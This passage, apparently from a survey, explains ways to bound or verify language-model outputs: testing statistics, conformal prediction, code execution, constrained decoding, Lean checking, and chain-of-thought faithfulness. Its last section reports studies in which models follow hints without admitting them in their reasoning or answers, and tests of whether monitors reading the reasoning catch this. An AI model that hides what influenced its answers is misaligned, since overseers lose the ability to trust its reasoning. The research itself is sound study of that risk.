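A proven bound on error can be much larger than the typical error. If 4,096 errors of size 1 have random signs, their total is typically around 64 in size. If nothing is known about the signs, the best provable bound on their total is 4,096. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel across layers.

Later work applied the approach to other mathematical tasks. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) turned competing explanations of the same kind of network into proofs, and its own explanation gave tighter bounds with less calculation. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) gave a formal proof for the feedforward part of a model that adds numbers as on a clock, which earlier studies had left unexplained. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the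 method for judging explanations. That has been its main use so far, because these models are small enough to test on every input. A proof would be much more useful for a language model, which nobody can test exhaustively, but there would also be far more unexplained error.

### Bounding a failure rate by testing

Random testing works for a model of any size and needs no explanation of how the model works. If the true failure rate is $p$, the probability of seeing no failures in $n$ independent runs is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit on $p$ is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

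$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

With no failures in 3,000 runs, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 0.1%. A single failure would raise it to about 0.16%. A service with a million requests a day could still fail up to 1,000 times a day without contradicting the test. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about three million runs without a failure.

The limit applies only to inputs drawn from the same source as the test inputs, so it doesn't cover a user who searches for a harmful prompt. The runs must also be independent. If a tester draws 30 questions and runs each one 100 times with repeatable greedy decoding, the 3,000 runs contain only 30 independent results, and the limit is about 9.5%.

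Estimating the probability of rare failures might take less computation if researchers could calculate it from the weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) does this for simple feedforward networks. Its method tracks the means of a layer's values, how the values vary together and, if needed, more detailed statistics, and calculates how each layer changes them without running any inputs. In networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the method beat sampling across a wide range of amounts of computation, in some cases by a factor of more than 100, and its advantage grew for rarer events.

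This method avoids the worst-case assumptions that weaken compact proofs, but it gives an estimate rather than a guarantee. The networks had random weights, normally distributed inputs and no attention. A trained transformer has structure that the method might miss, and a rare failure could depend on that structure.

### When every step has to be right

Small failure rates add up when an answer depends on many steps. If each of 100 independent steps is correct with probability 0.99, all of them are correct with probability

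$$0.99^{100}\approx0.366$$

or 37% of the time. For a 99% chance that all 100 are correct, each step would need to be correct about 99.99% of the time.

If errors at different steps are not independent, an average accuracy of 99% per step does not determine how many solutions are entirely correct. For example, if every solution has 100 steps, a model that misreads one question in 100, gets every step of that solution wrong and makes no other mistakes has this accuracy, and 99% of its solutions are entirely correct. A model that makes exactly one wrong step in every solution, each time in a different place, has the same accuracy per step, but none of its solutions are entirely correct.

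When one error causes others, more solutions are free of mistakes than the formula gives for the same average accuracy. For example, if the first mistake makes all later steps wrong, an average accuracy of 99% over 100 steps means that about 98% of solutions contain no mistake, because the wrong steps are concentrated in a few solutions. The formula can be made exact, with or without independence, by multiplying the probabilities that each step is correct given that all earlier steps were correct.

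A wrong step also doesn't always ruin the answer, since reasoning models sometimes correct their mistakes. The product therefore gives the chance of a flawless chain, which can be lower than the chance of a correct answer. Nobody has a reliable way to count the steps in hidden reasoning or to mark each one as right or wrong.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a model's uncertain answers into a set that contains the correct one with a chosen probability. The user collects $n$ questions with known answers and gives each correct answer a score $s$ that is higher when the model finds the answer less likely, such as one minus its probability. For an accepted error rate $\alpha$, the threshold $\hat q$ is the score in position $\lceil(n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$, counting from the lowest. The set for a new question $x$ contains every answer with a score up to the threshold, and the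 correct answer $y$ satisfies

$$\Pr\big[y\in C(x)\big]\ge1-\alpha,\qquad C(x)=\{y:\ s(x,y)\le\hat q\}$$

With 99 questions and $\alpha=0.1$, the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.96, the set for the Dallas question contains "Austin" (0.064) and "Dallas" (0.953) but not "Houston" (0.983). The sets are still valid when the model is poor, but they are large.

The method assumes exchangeability, meaning that the old questions and the new one could have come in any order with equal probability. The new score is then equally likely to have any rank among the old ones, which is enough for the proof. The assumption fails if users start asking harder questions. The guarantee is also an average over questions, so it could hold at 90% overall while the model does much worse on one subject.

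Steps within one chain of thought aren't exchangeable, since each depends on those before it. The error rates of separate guarantees for each step also add up, so ten steps with a 10% error rate each can leave no guarantee for the whole chain. It is better to treat each whole problem as one example. For each problem with known solutions, the user finds the lowest confidence threshold at which every step that passes is correct, and then chooses a single threshold high enough for 90% of problems.

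Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues (2025) adapt this to reasoning in *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*. Their method graphs which steps depend on which, so that it doesn't keep a conclusion after removing the step that supports it. They report 90% correctness by this stricter standard on mathematics problems, while keeping at least 80% of the original claims. The guarantee covers the remaining written steps but doesn't show whether the model used them to reach its answer.

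### What would remain in a deterministic model

Random sampling makes it harder to guarantee the output of a single run. The server may also add numbers in different orders, which can change the rounding, so a proof must leave a margin that covers every possible order. A fixed seed and repeatable kernels remove both problems and make some tests conclusive. If an application uses only 10,000 fixed prompts, running each one once establishes every output, as long as the weights, software and hardware stay the same.

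Even if the model were deterministic, most of the difficulty would remain for open-ended use. Ataei's hardness result, the loose bounds on deep networks and the unexplained errors in compact proofs all concern fixed functions with no random draws. The sensitivity to small changes that Jaca and colleagues measured also arises in a deterministic forward pass. There would also still be far too many possible prompts to test.

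## Moving intermediate steps outside the model

If nobody can bound what a model computes in its hidden states, one option is to rely less on those states. The model writes each important intermediate result in a form that another program can store, check and rerun, such as a line of code or a formal proof. The hidden states can then vary without affecting anything that depends only on the stored result.

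### One problem done three ways

A school buys 37 boxes of 48 pencils and gives away 259 pencils. A model that is asked how many are left and answers immediately outputs only "1,517". If it calculated the product, 1,776, that number existed only in its hidden states. When an answer like this is wrong, the user can't tell which step failed.

When the model writes out its steps, it outputs "37 × 48 = 1,776" and then "1,776 − 259 = 1,517". A calculator can check both lines. But the model still predicts every digit, so it may write 1,766 instead of 1,776 and use that in the next step.

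With executable steps, the model writes `print(37 * 48 - 259)` and Python runs it. Python's whole-number arithmetic is exact, so the saved line gives 1,517 every time and can be rerun without the model. If the model mistakenly writes a plus sign instead of the minus sign, Python gives 2,035 every time. The model may also write a different program when asked again. Only the execution is repeatable, and only if the program doesn't use unrecorded inputs such as the time or a web page.

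In longer problems, the model and Python take turns. *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning* describes this loop (*Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning*, 2025) as

$$c_t=f_\theta(q,h_t),\qquad r_t=\mathcal{I}(c_t)$$

where the model $f_\theta$ writes code $c_t$ from the question $q$ and the reasoning so far $h_t$, and the interpreter $\mathcal{I}$ returns the result $r_t$. The software adds the result to the text and the model continues. According to *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* (2025), models use the interpreter to explore and test ideas as well as to calculate.

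In *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?*, Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested whether writing code helps models by itself or only when another program runs it. They gave six models 40 kinds of task, including arithmetic, sorting and graph problems. The models answered 17.2% correctly when they reasoned in prose and 17.4% when they wrote a program and worked through it themselves, so writing code alone made almost no difference. When Python ran the same programs, accuracy rose to 48.8%.

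More than half of the answers were still wrong with Python, since running a program doesn't help if it solves the wrong problem. The models included GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and stronger models may need less help. All three versions required JSON output, which might have made reasoning in prose harder.

### How constrained decoding works

Other software can use a model's output only if it has the expected form. Constrained decoding enforces that form with a grammar, a set of rules that defines which texts are valid. In the method that *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) describes, a parser reads the output so far and returns the set $A$ of tokens that the grammar allows next. The decoder sets the probability of every other token to zero, which is called masking, and divides the remaining probabilities by their sum:

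$$q(x_t\mid x_{<t})=\frac{p(x_t\mid x_{<t})}{\sum_{v\in A}p(v\mid x_{<t})}\quad\text{for } x_t\in A$$

It then samples from $q$ or picks the most probable token. Suppose an answer field accepts only digits, and the model assigns 0.50 to "The", 0.45 to "1" and 0.05 to "2". After masking, "1" has a probability of 0.9 and "2" has 0.1.

If the model finishes its output, the result fits the grammar, but it can still be wrong. In an example from *The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026), a model asked for a 30-minute meeting produced a valid calendar entry lasting 180 minutes, which a calendar program would have accepted.

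Masking also changes how often each valid output appears. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a grammar that accepts 00000 and every five-digit string of zeros and ones that starts with 1. If the model assigns the same probability to all 32 possible strings, each of the 17 valid ones should appear one time in 17. But the mask allows both digits at the start, so the decoder picks 0 half the time. It then has to continue with zeros, so half of all outputs are 00000.

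The mask excludes tokens that cannot lead to a valid output, but it ignores how likely the model is to reach a valid output after each remaining token. To correct this, the decoder would multiply each token's probability by the chance that the model, continuing without a mask, would produce a valid output. That chance is 1/16 if the first token is 0, while a valid output is certain if the first token is 1. The corrected probabilities are therefore in the ratio 1 to 16, and 00000 appears one time in 17, as it should.

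*GrammarRL* (2026) points out that calculating these chances exactly is generally impractical for real grammars. *TreeCoder* (2025) lists three sampling methods that approach the correct distribution, but such methods can be slow. In Özgü and colleagues' tests, one took up to 20 times as long as plain masking. Their own method, which estimates the correction with a small trained model, reduced the divergence from the correct distribution by a factor of four to five on average and took at most 25% longer than masking. Without correction, the frequencies of masked outputs are a poor guide to the model's own probabilities, even over thousands of runs.

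### What masking does to accuracy

A strict grammar can prevent a model from reasoning in writing. In *CRANE*, Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues (2025) consider a grammar that allows only "yes" or "no". The model must then compute its answer in a single forward pass through a fixed number of layers. They prove that, under standard assumptions about numerical precision and computational complexity, no such model can correctly determine whether a route connects two points for networks of every size. This limitation disappears if the grammar also allows free text before the answer. Their method, which alternates between free reasoning and constrained output, improved accuracy by up to 10 percentage points on two reasoning benchmarks.

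Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, show that masking can't make the final answer less accurate if the prompt, the required format and the preceding reasoning $R$ stay the same. Let $y^*$ be the correct answer, and let $Z_t$ be the share of probability that falls on allowed tokens at step $t$ of that answer. If the grammar allows $y^*$, then

$$P_{\text{masked}}(y^*\mid R)=\frac{P(y^*\mid R)}{Z_1Z_2\cdots Z_T}\ \ge\ P(y^*\mid R)$$

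For example, if the mask removes 20% of the probability at one step, a correct answer's probability rises from 0.40 to 0.50. The result is compatible with the distortion in the binary example, where every string that starts with 1 keeps its original probability of 1/32 and 00000 gets all the probability that the mask removed from invalid strings. Masking can therefore make a wrong answer much more likely without making the correct one any more likely.

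The proof doesn't cover masks that also restrict the reasoning, and it counts a correct answer in the wrong format as an error. Experiments differ on both points. The table compares accuracy with format instructions in the prompt alone to accuracy when a mask also enforces the format. It includes results from *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026).

| Test | Prompt only | With a mask |
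|---|---|---|
| Ray: three models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters, simple tasks | 19.7% | 11.0% |
| Ray: calendar entries, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 91.5% | 48.0% |
| Lee and colleagues: six open models, mathematics, science and logic | 57.3% | 55.7% |
| Nguyen and colleagues: Qwen3.5-9B, joining the last letters of names after free reasoning | 86.8% | 89.9% |

In Ray's simple tasks, the mask raised the share of valid outputs from 61.5% to 100%. Accuracy fell, partly because the measure counts correct answers in unusable formats. If only usable answers count, accuracy fell from 12.0% to 11.0%.

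Ray's calendar result is harder to explain. All the outputs were valid without a mask, so a mask that enforced the same rules would have removed almost nothing. The large drop suggests something else differed, such as the prompt or the permitted order of the fields.

Lee and colleagues' models scored 61.5% when the prompt didn't ask for a format, so most of their loss came from being asked for one. Letting a model answer freely and convert the answer in a second call significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and reduced it in two. Three newer closed models lost little or nothing when the prompt asked for a format. But one of them, GPT-5.4-nano, scored 59 points lower in mathematics when a mask enforced XML. It often filled the answer field with a placeholder instead of doing the calculation.

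Further evidence supports the advice to reason first and format later. In *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026) let a one-billion-parameter model write a free draft before the constrained answer, which raised its accuracy on GSM8K from 15.2% to 39.0%. However, *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) cites a causal analysis that found no effect of the output format in 43 of 48 scenarios, so format constraints often do no harm.

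Masks can also interfere with other tools. *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes a system in which the model always produced valid JSON but could no longer use its tools, because the JSON grammar excluded the tokens it needed to call them.

### What a checker can establish

A proof assistant such as Lean is a program that checks whether each step of a formal proof follows from the assumptions and earlier results. If the checker is sound, meaning that it never accepts an invalid proof, any proof it accepts does prove the formal statement. This is true whether the model found the proof by careful reasoning, a shortcut or luck, and even if no one could make the model find it again.

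The checker can therefore make an unreliable model useful. Suppose each attempt has a 2% chance of producing a valid proof and the attempts are independent. At least one of 100 attempts succeeds with probability

$$1-0.98^{100}\approx0.87$$

The checker discards failed attempts, so in the other 13% of cases the user gets no proof rather than an invalid one. But Lean lets people mark a missing proof with the word "sorry", so the software must reject any submission that contains it.

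A valid proof also doesn't have to follow the argument the model wrote in words. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026) explains that Lean treats all proofs of the same proposition as equal. In its example from work on Euclid's *Elements*, a valid proof by symmetry reproduces none of Euclid's steps. The paper's method separately checks that the formal steps match the written ones, come in the same order and use the results the text cites.

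Ordinary tests show less than a proof does. If the only test of a program for the pencil problem is that it returns 7 for one box of 10 with three given away, a program that always prints 7 passes. More tests would catch this mistake, but they usually leave some inputs unchecked. Some problems, however, have complete checks that are easy to run. For example, a program can check a travel plan by confirming that every connection exists and the traveller arrives on time.

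Step verifiers check the lines of a solution one at a time. A calculator can do this for "37 × 48 = 1,776" without error, but it can't tell whether multiplication was the right operation. Developers can train a model to judge that, and such a verifier makes mistakes. If it accepts a share $a$ of correct solutions and a share $b$ of wrong ones, and a share $r$ of all solutions is correct, then the share of accepted solutions that are correct is

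$$\frac{ra}{ra+(1-r)b}$$

With $a=0.95$ and $b=0.10$, 96% of the solutions the verifier accepts are correct when 70% of all solutions are correct. On hard problems where only 5% are correct, this falls to 33%, so the same verifier is wrong about two out of three solutions it accepts. Generating attempts until one passes makes this worse on problems the model can't solve, because any attempt that passes is a verifier mistake.

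### Translating the problem correctly

Even a perfect checker can't verify that the formal statement means what the user intended. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives three Lean versions of the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set, such as a closed interval, attains its maximum. One is faithful, one omits the condition that the set isn't empty, and one reverses the order of "there is" and "for every", which makes the theorem trivial. According to the paper, current systems for translating mathematics into Lean accept all three.

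Without the extra condition, the theorem is false for an empty set, so Lean can't accept a complete proof of it, although people could still use it by mistake as an unproved assumption. The trivial version is true and easy to prove, so Lean would accept the proof, and a careless user would think the original theorem had been proved.

Errors can also come from the formal language itself. Lean defines subtraction on the whole numbers from zero up so that the result never falls below zero. If the school tried to give away 2,000 of its 1,776 pencils, the formal answer would be 0 instead of a shortage of 224. *Reasoning without Gold Standards* (2026) prompts a judge model to look for this kind of mismatch, but the judge is another verifier that can err.

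Checking translations is difficult partly because a statement can have several correct ones. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) collects 227 statements from university textbooks and provides no official Lean version of any of them. It flags 18 that were false as written or lost context when the researchers extracted them. A faithful translation of a false statement is also false, so *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026) judges faithfulness separately from whether the statement is true or has a proof.

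Many requests cannot be stated formally. No program can prove that a letter of condolence is tactful or that a business strategy is wise. Software can check some parts, such as the dates and sums in a business plan, but the model or a person must still make the main judgement.

### Whether the written steps produced the answer

The main objection to relying on written reasoning is that a model may write correct steps that had little to do with how it reached its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) points out that models sometimes do better on reasoning tasks when they process meaningless filler such as dots, or special pause tokens. Some of the benefit of a chain of thought could therefore come from the extra computation rather than the meaning of the words.

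Researchers often test faithfulness with hints, such as the professor's suggestion that Macar and colleagues used. They select the cases where the hint changes the answer and check whether the model mentions it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports the following for 10,506 such cases with open reasoning models:

| Where the model mentioned the hint | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| In both its reasoning and its answer | 32.4% |
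| Only in its reasoning | 55.4% |
| Only in its answer | 0.5% |
| In neither | 11.8% |

A user who saw only the answers would miss most of the hints' influence. The reasoning was much more informative, but the study detected mentions by keywords, and a model can mention a hint without admitting that it followed the hint. Measured faithfulness also depends heavily on the method of judging. *Lie to Me* (2026) used two automatic methods on the same kind of experiment and got overall faithfulness rates of 69.7% and 82.6%.

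*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that failing to mention a hint isn't the same as being unfaithful, because no short text can describe everything a network computes. Hint tests also lose their value if models stop following hints. According to an Anthropic report quoted in *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, used such hints much less often than earlier models, and in some settings almost never.

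Another test changes a step and lets the model continue. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) gives an example in which someone with five apples buys three more, and the step "5 + 3 = 8" is changed to "5 + 7 = 12". If the model continues with 12, it used the altered step. If it continues with 8 without comment, it did not use the step. If it points out the mistake and corrects it, it processed the step but could recover the right number from the question.

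This test can underestimate how much a model uses its reasoning. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) found that changing or removing a single step rarely had a meaningful effect, which it attributes to other steps repeating the same information. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) instead has the model answer before it finishes reasoning, to find the point after which its answer no longer changes. It uses only questions the model gets wrong without reasoning, so its results don't apply to questions the model can answer without it.

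The best reply to the objection also restricts the test to such questions. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”*, by the AI evaluation organisation METR, argues that a chain of thought is better understood as a scratchpad than as a complete account of the model's thinking. A model that can't solve a problem without its scratchpad has to write something useful there. METR tested this with clues to questions that the models couldn't otherwise answer. According to METR's *June August 2025 progress report*, when a model needed written reasoning to use a clue, the text almost always contained enough information for an automatic monitor to detect that the model had used it.

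This supports monitoring for complicated plans, which a model can't easily carry out in a single pass. It is less reassuring about simple influences, such as a preference for the answer a professor suggested. As *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) notes, even a model that depends on its written steps may also do relevant computation that it doesn't write down.

If a model writes a Python program that calculates 1,517 and the software sends the result directly to the user, the program certainly produced the answer. If the result goes back to the model first, the model can still output a different number. In both cases, the decision to multiply 37 by 48 and subtract 259 came from the model's hidden states, and running the program doesn't explain it.
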